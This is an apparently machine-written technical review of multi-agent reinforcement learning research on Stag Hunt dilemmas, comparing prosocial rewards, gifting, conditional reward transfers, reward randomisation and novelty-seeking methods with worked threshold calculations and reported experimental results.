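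Joint catches in Markov Stag Hunt are much harder to find. If the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares when an agent steps on the stag, it will be on the same square only 1 time in 25. The agent therefore loses on average unless the penalty is below about 0.21. A prosocial agent counts only half of its own penalty, but this raises the limit only to about 0.42.

The stag chases the nearest agent, which makes a joint catch even less likely because the other agent is usually farther away. Early in training, the agent being chased tends to run into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away from it. If both agents are prosocial, each has an extra reason to join in when the stag is chasing the other, since this turns its partner's penalty into a reward.

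### Why cooperation shrinks gradually in Escalation

Average payoffs changed quite smoothly with risk and prosociality in both versions of Escalation, but more abruptly in Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this difference to the range of policies available. In the Escalation games, agents can cooperate for any number of steps, and both the reward and the risk increase with each step. In Harvest, the policies that matter are always waiting and never waiting, and in Markov Stag Hunt they are always hunting and never hunting.

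The threshold formula shows how a gradual change can come about. Suppose that two agents who leave the path at the same moment both avoid the penalty. With a streak of length T and a penalty multiplier k, the next step is a small Stag Hunt with h = 1, c = m = 0 and g = −kT. Leaving aside any later rewards, its threshold is

p* = kT / (1 + kT).

An agent whose partner continues 95% of the time should therefore stop when kT reaches about 19. That allows about 19 steps if k is 1, 10 if it is 2 and 5 if it is 4. Raising the penalty shortens the streak but doesn't eliminate cooperation. Setting α to 0.5 halves the threshold probability, so a prosocial agent would continue with this partner however long the streak.

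Agents can learn to cooperate suddenly, even if cooperation changes gradually across levels of risk. For an undergraduate thesis, *The Evolution of Trust*, Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) rebuilt the three grid games as open-source software and trained agents on them with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the long-run reward of each move. The Escalation agents made almost no progress for 15,000 episodes, then learned to maintain long streaks within the next 5,000.

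In the thesis's Markov Stag Hunt experiments, agents trained with a penalty of 1 eventually hunted more than agents trained with a penalty of 0.5, contrary to the usual effect of risk. Nesterov-Rappoport suggests that the higher risk made hunting more attractive. I'm more inclined to attribute the difference to luck, since there was only one run at each penalty.

### What the payoff table leaves out

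Like g in the matrix game, the fraction of a plant's life spent young affects which outcome the agents reach but hardly changes what they earn there. Slow-ripening plants take up space on a board that holds only four plants, so Peysakhovich and Lerer's claim that this fraction doesn't change those earnings at all can only be roughly true.

The stag's movement matters too. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away from the agents, the agents never learned to hunt it at reasonably large penalties. The reward for a joint catch was the same as before, but agents moving at random were very unlikely to land on a fleeing stag together.

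In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) examined such features more systematically. They adapted Nesterov-Rappoport's software so that each episode resembled a single play of the matrix game. An agent's part in the episode ends with its first reward, after which it stays frozen until the other agent has also received one. Each agent earns 25 for a joint catch and 2 for a plant, and loses 1 for meeting the stag alone.

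With these payoffs, the matrix game has a hunting threshold of 3/26, or about 0.115, so two agents that start by hunting half the time should easily learn to hunt. Hunting is payoff-dominant, and it is also risk-dominant because h − c is 23 and m − g is 3, although Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium.

They created eight versions of the game by varying where the agents start, where the stag starts and how it moves. In each version, they trained five pairs of selfish agents with PPO for 4 million steps.

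| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag follows nearest agent | Stag moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fixed corners | In the centre | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |
| At random | In the centre | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |
| In fixed corners | At random | Hunting and foraging | Hunting and foraging |
| At random | At random | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |

Agents in three of the eight versions foraged almost exclusively, even though all eight had the same rewards. Yasir and colleagues attribute this to "environment complexity", meaning the number of randomised features. The stag's movement seems to explain the foraging better than that number does. Agents foraged when only the stag's movement was random, but still hunted when the starting positions of both the stag and the agents were random. However, agents also hunted in one version with a randomly moving stag, where the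 stag's starting position was random and the agents' were fixed, for reasons that remain unclear.

Yasir and colleagues searched for better training settings and ran the three foraging versions for 48 million steps, but the agents still foraged. They also trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it foraged in the same three versions. A single controller has no partner to distrust, so the obstacle seems to have been finding the joint hunt. The controller also has the same objective as two agents with α = 0.5, so making both agents prosocial might well have failed here too.

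A temporary change in payoffs got the agents to hunt. Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for foraging and subtracted 0.5 from the agents' reward at every step, so only hunting earned anything. After 2 million steps, they restored the original payoffs and trained the same agents for another 2 million. The agents continued to hunt often enough to earn far more than foragers, so in this case cooperation survived a change in payoffs during learning.

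They then paired these hunters with one another and with the earlier foragers. Two hunters averaged between 8 and 15 points each, depending on the version, so many of their hunts still failed. A hunter paired with a forager averaged about 0.5, and two foragers about 1.9 each. Putting these averages into the threshold formula gives values between 0.10 and 0.19. The payoff table therefore favours hunting even after allowing for failed hunts, and it doesn't predict what the original agents learned.

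A chasing stag hindered a lone prosocial agent in the earlier experiments, but here it made hunting easier to learn. The two results come from different comparisons. A stag that approaches the agents is more dangerous to whichever one it reaches first, but it also gives them more chances to catch it together than a stag that wanders or runs away.

### Sequential Stag Hunts since 2025

Several recent experiments use predator–prey games in which the whole team shares one reward, so no agent has a selfish reason to forage. Penalties for failed hunts still make cooperation harder to learn. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the team gains 10 when at least two predators capture prey together and loses 2 or 4 when one attempts a capture alone. If moving earns no reward, attempting a capture is worthwhile only when a partner joins more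 than 17% of the time with a penalty of 2, or 29% with a penalty of 4. Exploring agents seldom coordinate that often, so they come to underestimate the value of a joint capture.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods that estimate a team's value by combining a separate estimate for each agent. With eight predators and no penalty for lone captures, every method did well. As the penalty rose towards 5, predators trained with existing methods stopped attempting captures and their return fell to about zero, while the paper's new method still performed well. Agents trained to maximise the team's reward can evidently still fail to cooperate if the learning algorithm misjudges the value of cooperation.

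Better estimates can also speed up learning. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) used a grid game in which stags and hares move randomly and the team receives a penalty whenever too few agents try to catch a stag. Agents needed less experience to learn when their critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward during training, used joint information about the team.

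Delayed rewards can also make cooperation harder to learn. In a mushroom-gathering game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, picking mushrooms that benefit everyone is the best strategy even for a selfish agent. PPO agents did not learn this strategy without a curriculum, because much of the benefit came many steps later, when other agents picked such mushrooms too.

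Methods that work in matrix games have given less clear results in richer environments. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that accounting for a partner's learning broadly helped neural-network agents too, but the results were noisier than in their matrix Stag Hunt. Morri and colleagues tested their cooperative agents in a small version of Clean Up, where threatening to withdraw cooperation no longer gave an advantage. Total reward averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 when one partner could switch to punishment, and 18 when that partner always cooperated. With only five runs and standard deviations of up to 5, this ranking could easily be due to chance.

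Risk aversion can also determine which animal agents learn to collect in a grid world. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents with little risk aversion learned to collect stags, while highly risk-averse agents learned to collect hares.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, studied agents that plan instead of learning by trial and error. On a 20×20 grid, most agents watched how the others moved, inferred which prey they were after and chose their own target accordingly. Some agents instead headed for a stag and never reconsidered. The value of these committed agents depended on how many hunters a stag required:

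- With two, they lowered the group's payoff, because the flexible agents already coordinated well.
- With three or four, a few of them helped but too many did harm.
- With five or six, the group earned more with each one added.
- With seven or more, a few made no difference, and only a larger number brought any improvement.

In most of these settings, the most committed agents earned less than the least committed ones. Whether commitment helped a group also depended on the stag's value. When a stag required four hunters and was worth 50 to each hunter, groups whose members all chose a target once and stuck to it achieved a normalised payoff of 0.78, against 0.72 for groups that kept replanning. When the stag was worth only 10 to each, the committed groups did worse, with 0.51 against 0.61.

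## Letting agents give each other reward during training

A designer who imposes a prosocial reward changes an agent's objective. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) leaves the agents selfish but lets each one give some of its reward to its partner, along with hunting or foraging. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup had introduced gifting a year earlier. Wang and colleagues applied it to the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1), with g at −2, −6 and −10, which they call low, medium and high risk.

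### Zero-sum gifting

In each round, an agent gives either nothing or a fixed amount γ. It therefore has four actions: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. The gift comes out of the giver's own reward, and the other agents share it equally. With N agents, gifting changes agent i's reward by

−xᵢ + (sum of the other agents' gifts) / (N − 1),

where xᵢ is what agent i gives. These changes add up to zero across the group, which is why the mechanism is called zero-sum.

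Wang and colleagues prove that gifting does not change the equilibria, or stable outcomes, of any one-shot game. If the other agents' choices are fixed, an agent that hunts and gives gets the same payoff and incoming gifts as one that only hunts, but loses the γ it gives away. The same is true of foraging. Giving is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that some other action always yields more reward, so no equilibrium in fixed actions can include a gift. Every equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium when gifting is allowed but nobody gives. No agent can gain by switching between hunting and foraging, because it couldn't in the original game, and adding a gift would only reduce its reward.

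This argument is not specific to the Stag Hunt, so it also shows that gifting cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument fails in a repeated game because a partner can respond to a gift in later rounds.

### How a losing action can change the outcome

Selfish agents should learn to stop giving each other reward, and they do, but the gifts they make before then can still determine which equilibrium they reach. In one run that Wang and colleagues started with frequent gifts, the gifts died out and the agents ended up hunting together.

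Wang and colleagues modelled two agents that follow exact policy gradients. With g = −6 and a gift of 10, more starting policies led to joint hunting than without gifts. They tried gifts from 1 to 20 at all three risk levels, and larger gifts helped more.

In their gradient model, a gift affects the gradients only through the reward the giver loses. The partner receives the gift whether it hunted or foraged, so the gift raises the expected reward of both actions equally and leaves the hunting threshold at 0.875. The basin would grow by exactly as much if the partner never received the gift. Their explanation, that a gift encourages the partner to hunt by reducing its risk, therefore can't be right for this model.

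An example shows how the cost can help. Suppose each agent starts with these probabilities:

| | Without giving | And giving |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 40% | 10% |
| Forage | 10% | 40% |

Each agent hunts half the time. Leaving aside incoming gifts, hunting earns −2 on average and foraging earns 1, while giving subtracts a further 10. The overall average is −5.5, so when the agent doesn't give, foraging beats the average by 6.5 and hunting beats it by 3.5. But policy gradient multiplies each margin by how often the agent takes that action, and the agent hunts without giving 40% of the time and forages without giving 10% of the time. Of the parameters for these two actions, the one for hunting therefore rises faster, in proportion to 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4, compared with 0.1 × 6.5 = 0.65 for foraging.

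The agents increasingly favor hunting over foraging, even though foraging earns more reward. If both keep following their average updates, they pass the 0.875 threshold before they stop giving each other reward, and go on to hunt together. Without the gift actions, a pair with the same four-to-one preference for hunting would hunt 80% of the time, which is below the threshold, and would learn to forage.

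The example also shows why the gift must be larger when the risk is higher. Giving adds γ × G × (a − b) to hunting's lead over foraging, where G is how often the agent gives, and a and b are its probabilities of hunting and foraging without giving. The danger of hunting alone reduces that lead, more so as g falls. From the starting point above, the two effects cancel in the first update if the gift is about 1.7 at low risk, 5 at medium risk and 8.3 at high risk.

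If b is larger than a, the same term pushes the agent towards foraging. Gifting therefore strengthens whichever preference an agent already has. It helps overall in these games because the thresholds are so high that many pairs that initially prefer hunting would otherwise abandon it.

### Results by level of risk

Wang and colleagues also trained agents that had to learn the payoffs from experience. Each agent used its own deep Q-network and usually took the action with the highest estimated reward. The probability that it picked at random instead fell from 0.3 to 0.01 during training. The gift was 10, and each figure below comes from 1,024 runs with random initial networks.

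| Game | Joint hunting without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (g = −2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (g = −6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (g = −10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeated game, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Without gifting, joint hunting disappears as the risk rises. With gifting, it stays close to 20% in all three two-player one-shot games.

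The exploration rate probably explains the first pattern. In about a quarter of runs, both initial networks will favour hunting by chance. At the initial exploration rate, such agents hunt 85% of the time. At low risk, this is above the threshold of 75%, so they can keep hunting, and 25.4% of pairs ended up hunting. But 85% is just below the medium-risk threshold of 87.5% and well below the high-risk threshold of 91.7%, so at those risk levels these pairs start learning to forage unless exploration falls soon enough. Gifting seems to keep most of these pairs hunting but to lead few of the others to hunt, which fits the gradient model. However, Q-networks don't learn by policy gradient, and Wang and colleagues didn't test a version in which the gifts vanish, so it isn't clear whether receiving gifts mattered in these runs.

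At low risk, most pairs that favour hunting learn to hunt without gifting, so gifting can help only a few of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder and leave each agent less certain of what its partner will do. The drop from 25.4% to 22.0% is a little under two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

In the three- and four-player games, each agent plays every other agent and earns the average payoff from its games. Gifting helped less in these games because more agents have to favour hunting at the same time, and a gift of 10 gives each of three partners only 3.3.

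In the repeated game, agents play ten rounds and see their partner's last action. Gifting raised joint hunting from 0% to 19.7%. The proof doesn't apply here, and agents could in principle learn to hunt only when they receive gifts. Wang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Even with gifting, only about one in five two-player runs ended in joint hunting. Gifting also requires the designer to be able to add actions for both agents, whereas Peysakhovich and Lerer needed to change only one agent's reward.

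### A gift tuned to one set of payoffs

Like Peysakhovich and Lerer, Wang and colleagues trained new agents for each value of g, so no agent experienced a change in payoffs. A gift of 10 suits the harsher games, but a designer who doubled every payoff would also have to double the gift to keep its effect.

Gifting no longer protects agents once they have learned to hunt and stopped giving. But with an exploration rate of 0.01, agents that otherwise always hunt do so 99.5% of the time. By the threshold formula, they would keep hunting until g fell to about −198, whether or not gifts had helped them learn to hunt.

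Shcherbinin and colleagues also treat their method as temporary. They report that once agents have entered the hunting basin, they can gradually stop accounting for their partner's learning without reducing coordination.

### Transfers that depend on what the partner did

A transfer lowers the hunting threshold if it specifically compensates a lone hunter. Suppose a forager has to pay t to a partner who hunts alone. The lone hunter then gets g + t and the forager c − t, and the threshold becomes

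(m − g − t) / (h + m − g − c).

At g = −10, a conditional payment of 10 lowers the threshold from 0.917 to 0.083, while an unconditional gift of the same size leaves it unchanged. Hunting is always at least as good as foraging when the conditional payment t is at least m − g. This minimum is 3, 7 and 11 at the three risk levels. Agents never have to make the payment when both hunt.

A selfish forager wouldn't choose to make this payment, so someone has to enforce it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes a related idea, k-implementation, in which an outsider promises payments that depend on the outcome, making each player's equilibrium action best whatever the others do. In a Stag Hunt, the outsider could promise to compensate anyone who hunts alone, and would then pay nothing once everyone hunts. But side payments don't always help. The same paper cites earlier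 work on games with efficient outcomes where every equilibrium with side payments is inefficient.

Some recent learning methods make the transfer depend on how the partner is doing. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), an agent sends its partner a token, which adds to the partner's reward, if its own situation isn't getting worse. The partner returns a positive token if its own situation isn't getting worse either, and a negative one otherwise. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, so MATE isn't zero-sum. Altmann and colleagues show that in a Prisoner's Dilemma the token must be at least the larger of m − g and (c − h)/3. If tokens had the same effect on payoffs in a Stag Hunt, where c is less than h, the requirement would again be m − g.

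*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a low-risk repeated Stag Hunt. The Q-learning agents used simulated quantum circuits in place of ordinary networks, and gifts and MATE tokens were both worth 1. Over 15 runs, agents with zero-sum gifting stopped giving gifts and did not learn to hunt after seeing their partner cooperate. Agents using a version of MATE that takes expected future reward into account hunted together almost all the time. The comparison favours conditional transfers, but sending a MATE token did not reduce the sender's own reward, which gave MATE an advantage, and the gifts were a tenth the size of those Wang and colleagues used.

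*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the transfers zero-sum but lets agents adjust them. Each agent estimates how much better off its partner's action left it than the action it had expected would have. The more the partner helped, the larger the share of its reward the agent gives its partner. In a simulation covering many payoff tables, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate fully throughout the range of Stag Hunt payoffs.

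The games above fall outside that region. Kong and colleagues set h = 1 and m = 0 and let g go no lower than −1, whereas Wang and colleagues' three games have g at −3, −7 and −11 on the same scale. When c = m, the highest threshold in Kong and colleagues' simulation is 0.5, although their tables with larger values of c have higher thresholds.

### How much reward agents must share

Agents can also agree in advance to exchange a fixed share of everything they earn. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* calls the largest share they can keep the self-interest level. For two players in a Stag Hunt, this level is (c − m)/(c − g), or 1 − α*. With h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, each player can keep two thirds.

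In the games Wang and colleagues used, c equals m, so the players would have to exchange all of their reward. The paper's guarantee that players can keep at least an equal share applies only to games where an extra cooperator always raises the group's total. In these games, a lone hunter doesn't raise it.

Players in larger groups may have to share more of their reward. If n players all play the two-thirds game with one another and average their payoffs, each can keep at most 2/(n + 1) of its reward, or a third in a group of five. In a ring where each player's payoff depends on one neighbour, each can still keep two thirds in a group of any size, as long as it gives the rest to that neighbour. This all assumes that the players can make binding agreements.

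In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, exchanging rewards led agents away from selfish behaviour they had already learned. Seven agents harvested apples that stop growing back if the group picks a patch bare. Their collective reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, the shift away from selfish behaviour came when agents kept between 25% and 29%. One agent learned to clean full-time, and all of its reward came from the others' transfers.

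These agents shared rewards because the experimenters required it. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) instead lets players choose whether their learning agents can pay one another, and examines when allowing payments benefits the players.

### Transfers when payoffs change during training

Altmann and colleagues tested transfers while rewards were changing. Their method, DRIVE, does not fix the size of the gift. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, who reply with the difference between their own average reward and the reported one. Each then adjusts its reward by that difference. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this eventually swaps the two agents' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects. The same swap in a Stag Hunt would give a lone hunter c and its partner g. A fully selfless agent (α = 1) values these outcomes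 in the same way, so hunting would never be worse than foraging.

The experiments used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two grid games. Over 4,000 rounds of training, the rewards rose fivefold, shrank to about 2% of their original size, increased in steps or oscillated. DRIVE maintained cooperation through the first three changes and recovered from brief dips when rewards oscillated. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, deteriorated in nearly every case and sometimes did worse than learners with no transfers.

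The rewards changed in the same way for every agent, and the game kept its structure except when the rewards briefly shrank to almost zero. In a Stag Hunt, such changes don't affect p*. DRIVE's ability to adapt to a new reward scale therefore doesn't show that it would cope if only g fell.

DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. Altmann and colleagues' own analysis shows that a defector that never reports its reward avoids the penalty and keeps the full payoff from defecting. They argue that such a defector also loses the benefits of the exchange, but in the two-player case it is unclear what those benefits are, because the exchange adds nothing when both agents cooperate.

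## Training on altered payoffs, then returning to the original game

Yasir and colleagues knew that the reward for foraging discouraged hunting, and they got agents to hunt by removing that reward and later restoring it. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, that a designer who doesn't know which payoff to change can draw payoffs at random. They train a separate pair of agents on each of several randomly altered versions of a game, test every pair on the original payoffs, and continue training the best pair on those payoffs. They call the technique reward randomisation and the full algorithm Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient (RPG). Agents trained this way learn to cooperate under altered payoffs and then have to keep cooperating under the original ones.

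### How rarely ordinary training finds the hunt

Tang and colleagues begin with the payoff table. The a, b, c and d in their paper correspond to h, c, g and m here. Their Theorem 1 concerns two agents whose initial probabilities of hunting are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let

ε = (h − c) / (m − g),

which compares what an agent gains by joining a hunter with what it loses by hunting alone. If ε is below 1, policy gradient reaches joint hunting with probability at most

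(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula for p* by m − g gives p* = 1/(1 + ε), so the bound equals 1 − (p*)². Both agents start below the hunting threshold with probability (p*)². In that case, each learns to hunt less and they end up foraging, so the probability that they end up hunting together is at most 1 − (p*)².

With h = 4, c = 3 and m = 1, the results are as follows.

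| g | p* | Upper bound, 1 − (p*)² | Actual share, 2(1 − p*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The bound is loose because it counts every start in which at least one agent is above p*, and most of those pairs still end up foraging. The last column gives the exact share of starts that lead to hunting if policy gradient adjusts the two probabilities directly in small steps. When one agent is above p* and the other is below, the first hunts less and the second hunts more, each at a speed proportional to the other agent's distance from p*. The pair ends up hunting if the two initial probabilities add up to more than 2p*. For p* above one half, those starting points form a triangle of area 2(1 − p*)².

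Restarting therefore works poorly when the risk is high. At g = −100, a 99% chance of finding joint hunting at least once requires at least 234 restarts by the bound and about 24,000 by the exact share.

### Learning under random payoffs

Theorem 2 covers the same search when all four payoffs in each table are random. If a new pair of agents learns on each table, the chance that at least one of N pairs learns to hunt is at least 1 − 0.6^N. This lower bound is 92% for five tables and over 99% for ten.

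A random table belongs to one of four equally likely types:

- If h > c and g > m, hunting pays better whatever the partner does, so every pair learns to hunt.
- If h > c and m > g, matching the partner is best. By symmetry, half of these pairs learn to hunt and half to forage.
- If c > h and g > m, one agent learns to hunt and the other to forage.
- If c > h and m > g, both learn to forage.

Adding up the successes gives 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8. This is slightly less than the 0.4 per table that the theorem implies, but the difference hardly matters, since ten tables still give a 99.1% chance.

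This calculation doesn't use the original game's g. The agents don't face the danger of hunting alone in that game while they are deciding what to do, whether a lone hunter would lose 6 or 101. About two thirds of the successes come from tables in which hunting alone beats foraging together, so the agents there need neither luck nor trust to start hunting.

The designer still has to recognise a good pair. In this example, testing each pair on the original payoffs is enough, because two hunters earn 4 each, two foragers earn 1 each, and a hunter and a forager average −1 when g = −5.

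### Why hunting survives the return

Joint hunting is a strict equilibrium of every Stag Hunt, meaning that an agent that switches alone earns less. In the example, an agent that deserts a reliable hunter has its payoff drop from 4 to 3. The difficult part was getting the agents to hunt together. They already do so when they return to the original game, where ordinary learning helps keep them hunting.

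The agents keep cooperating only if they hunt often enough when they return to the original game. Suppose each hunts 99% of the time after training on an altered table. That is well above the threshold at g = −5 and at g = −20. At g = −100, the threshold is 0.9902, and hunting earns 2.96 on average against 2.98 for foraging, so the pair would slowly learn to forage. Theorem 2 counts pairs that have finished learning and does not account for leftover exploration. At g = −100, an agent that explores by acting at random must do so less than about 2% of the time.

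If the original game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, further training would undo any cooperation learned under altered payoffs.

For games with more than one decision, Tang and colleagues alter the rewards attached to events and leave the rules of movement alone. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a family of possible reward functions and draw N of them at random.
2. Train a new pair of agents by policy gradient on each one.
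3. Evaluate every pair with the original rewards and select the best.
4. Fine-tune that pair by policy gradient on the original game.

The fourth step begins with a warm start for the critic, which supplies the baseline b in the policy gradient update. A critic trained on altered rewards may predict a reward of 10 for a joint hunt that now yields 4. Each joint hunt then falls 6 short of the baseline, so the update makes hunting less likely. Occasional foraging corrects for this in the long run because its reward falls even further short. But if an agent hunts 99% of the time, about half of all batches of 64 actions contain no foraging, and every update from such a batch makes hunting less likely. The warm start removes this error by retraining the critic on the original rewards before the policy changes.

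### Monster-Hunt and Escalation

Monster-Hunt lasts 50 steps on a 5×5 grid with two agents, two apples and a monster. The monster moves towards the nearest agent. An agent that meets it alone loses 2, while two agents that meet it together earn 5 each. An apple is worth 2.

If the game were a single choice between the monster and an apple, it would have h = 5, c = m = 2 and g = −2. Its threshold would be only 0.57, and about 37% of random pairs would learn to hunt. Agents do far worse on the grid. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran policy gradient with restarts for 20 iterations in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* and found only apple-eating. The danger of meeting the monster alone explains only part of this. Untrained agents also seldom make a joint catch, as in Markov Stag Hunt.

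RPG found the best strategy, in which the agents stay together and chase the monster, and a less efficient form of cooperation, in which both wait in a corner for the monster to come to them. Zhou and colleagues found that RPG missed a third form, waiting together at an edge. Random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, found only apple-eating. MAVEN, an exploration method designed for several agents, found the strategy of waiting in the corner. Better exploration can therefore lead to some cooperation in this game, though it didn't lead to the chase in their test.

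Altered rewards probably helped in two ways. When the sampled rewards make apples worthless or harmful, the monster is the main source of reward. When they remove the penalty, an agent can approach the monster without learning to run away. Yasir and colleagues' curriculum relied on the first change.

In Escalation, the penalty multiplier was 0.9, and stopping together after any given number of steps is an equilibrium. Of the earlier methods Zhou and colleagues tested, only RPG found any cooperative equilibrium.

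Under the earlier threshold formula for Escalation, which ignores later rewards, an agent should continue after 10 steps only if its partner will continue with probability above 0.90. After 49 steps, that threshold rises to 0.98. A pair trained with a small penalty could therefore cooperate reliably enough for the early steps but not for the later ones. Fine-tuning would then shorten their streak of cooperation rather than eliminate it.

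### Agar.io and the shared-reward baseline

The third game is a version of Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells around a dish and gain mass by eating smaller ones. Larger cells move more slowly. Tang and colleagues used two learning agents and small scripted cells that run away. One agent has trouble catching these cells, but two can surround them. They must stay close together to do this, which lets the larger agent eat its partner for a big immediate reward.

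Tang and colleagues varied the weight on the reward for eating the partner and the share of the partner's reward that an agent adds to its own. In the original game, the weight is 1 and the share is 0. Setting both to 1 gives the shared-reward baseline, which has the same objective as a pair of prosocial agents with α = 0.5, apart from a factor of two.

The experiment used two versions of the game. In the standard version, an agent gains a point for each unit of mass it gains and loses a point for each unit it loses. The aggressive version has no penalty for losing mass. The table gives the average number of times agents caught a scripted cell with their partner nearby, and the average number of times they attacked their partner.

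| Version | Weight on eating partner | Share of partner's reward | Joint catches | Attacks | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 | Competition |
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.53 | Cooperation |
| Aggressive | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.55 | Sacrifice |
| Aggressive | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.35 | Cooperation |
| Aggressive | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.52 | Cooperation |
| Aggressive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | Trading mass |

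In the standard version, sharing rewards more than quadrupled the number of joint catches. A designer who used a prosocial reward would not have needed to randomise anything else.

The same reward failed in the aggressive version, where joint catches almost disappeared. The smaller agent learned to let the larger one eat it, because the larger agent's gain counted for both of them and losing mass carried no penalty. Once the reward for eating the partner was removed, agents cooperated even if they shared no reward. So in this version, the temptation to eat the partner had prevented cooperation, and concern for the partner's reward made the problem worse.

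The last row of the table describes an unplanned behaviour in which each agent split into smaller cells and ate part of the other without killing it. The smaller agent then left to catch scripted cells until it was large enough to split again, and the cycle repeated. Because only gains counted, not losses, the agents could keep earning reward by passing mass back and forth. This earned more than any of the other four behaviours in the aggressive version, although agents trained with the same weights sometimes learned to cooperate or to sacrifice themselves.

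This result complicates the algorithm's third step, which selects the pair with the highest original reward. In a Stag Hunt table, that pair is the cooperative one, because hunting together gives both players their highest reward. In a more complex game, the selected pair may be one that exploits a loophole. The sacrificing agents also seem to have missed their best joint outcome, since trading mass earned more total reward. Sharing rewards gives agents a common objective but doesn't ensure that they find the best way to pursue it.

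The counts in the altered rows are for agents trained under those rewards, so they don't show how much cooperation remained after the agents returned to the original game. The evidence for that is the agents' payoffs. RPG's policies earned each player much more than the policies that policy gradient found on the original rewards, and fine-tuning the best RPG policy raised payoffs further.

### Methods that need no list of rewards to vary

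To randomise rewards, a designer must know which events the game rewards and be able to change the reward for each. To avoid this requirement, Zhou and colleagues developed Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO), which trains policies one after another and makes each new one differ from those before it.

After each episode, RSPO calculates how likely each earlier policy would have been to take the same actions. If the episode is unlikely enough under all of them, the agents learn from the game's own reward. Otherwise, RSPO ignores that reward and gives a bonus for behaving differently from those policies. Once every episode is different enough, the bonus disappears and the agents automatically return to the original payoffs.

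In Monster-Hunt, RSPO found apple-eating, both kinds of waiting and the chase within 20 iterations. A bonus for unusual actions was not enough to find the chase, because agents can wait together in many different ways. RSPO also needed a bonus for reaching situations where a predictor trained on an earlier policy misjudged the reward. In Escalation, RSPO found full cooperation on its second iteration and an average of 7.7 different equilibria in ten iterations.

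When it returns to the original game, the method has a weakness that reward randomisation lacks. A policy may settle at the limit of what the novelty rule allows, even though it would improve by becoming more like an earlier policy. Such a policy is not an equilibrium of the original game, and further training without the rule would change it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a well-chosen novelty threshold often prevents it.

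Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) put a similar idea to commercial use in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, training an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of an ice hockey game. Twenty independent runs with the ordinary reward produced only two strategies, a snapshot in 9 runs and a backhand in 11. They then withheld the reward for any shot that was the same type as one already found and within 2 metres of its position. Ten rounds of this produced ten strategies, including the original two. The agent has no partner, so the experiment doesn't test trust, but it shows that restarting training with the same reward can produce little variety.

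Shcherbinin and colleagues leave the payoffs alone and temporarily change the learning rule instead, phasing out the term for the partner's future learning. This term doesn't disappear at the equilibria of the original game, so leaving it on would in principle shift where learning stops. In 80 runs of a matrix Stag Hunt, 31% of ordinary pairs cooperated, compared with 41% when the term was left on and 42.5% when it was phased out, so leaving it on did no visible harm at this length of training.

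In a version of the cooking game Overcooked where neither cook can make soup alone, none of 25 neural-network runs that switched back to ordinary learning at a fixed time reached the success threshold, while ordinary PPO reached it in four runs. Shcherbinin and colleagues' guarantee applies only to agents that are already in the cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction when they switch, and switching at a fixed time doesn't ensure that. Tang and colleagues' evaluation step is useful here because it tests whether a pair cooperates under the original rewards before fine-tuning starts.

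### Agents that adapt to their partner

Fine-tuning produces two agents that cooperate with each other, but if one of them meets a partner that forages, hunting lowers its payoff. Tang and colleagues therefore also use the whole collection of policies as training partners for a new agent. In each episode, the new agent plays with one of them and has to work out how to respond from that partner's behaviour.

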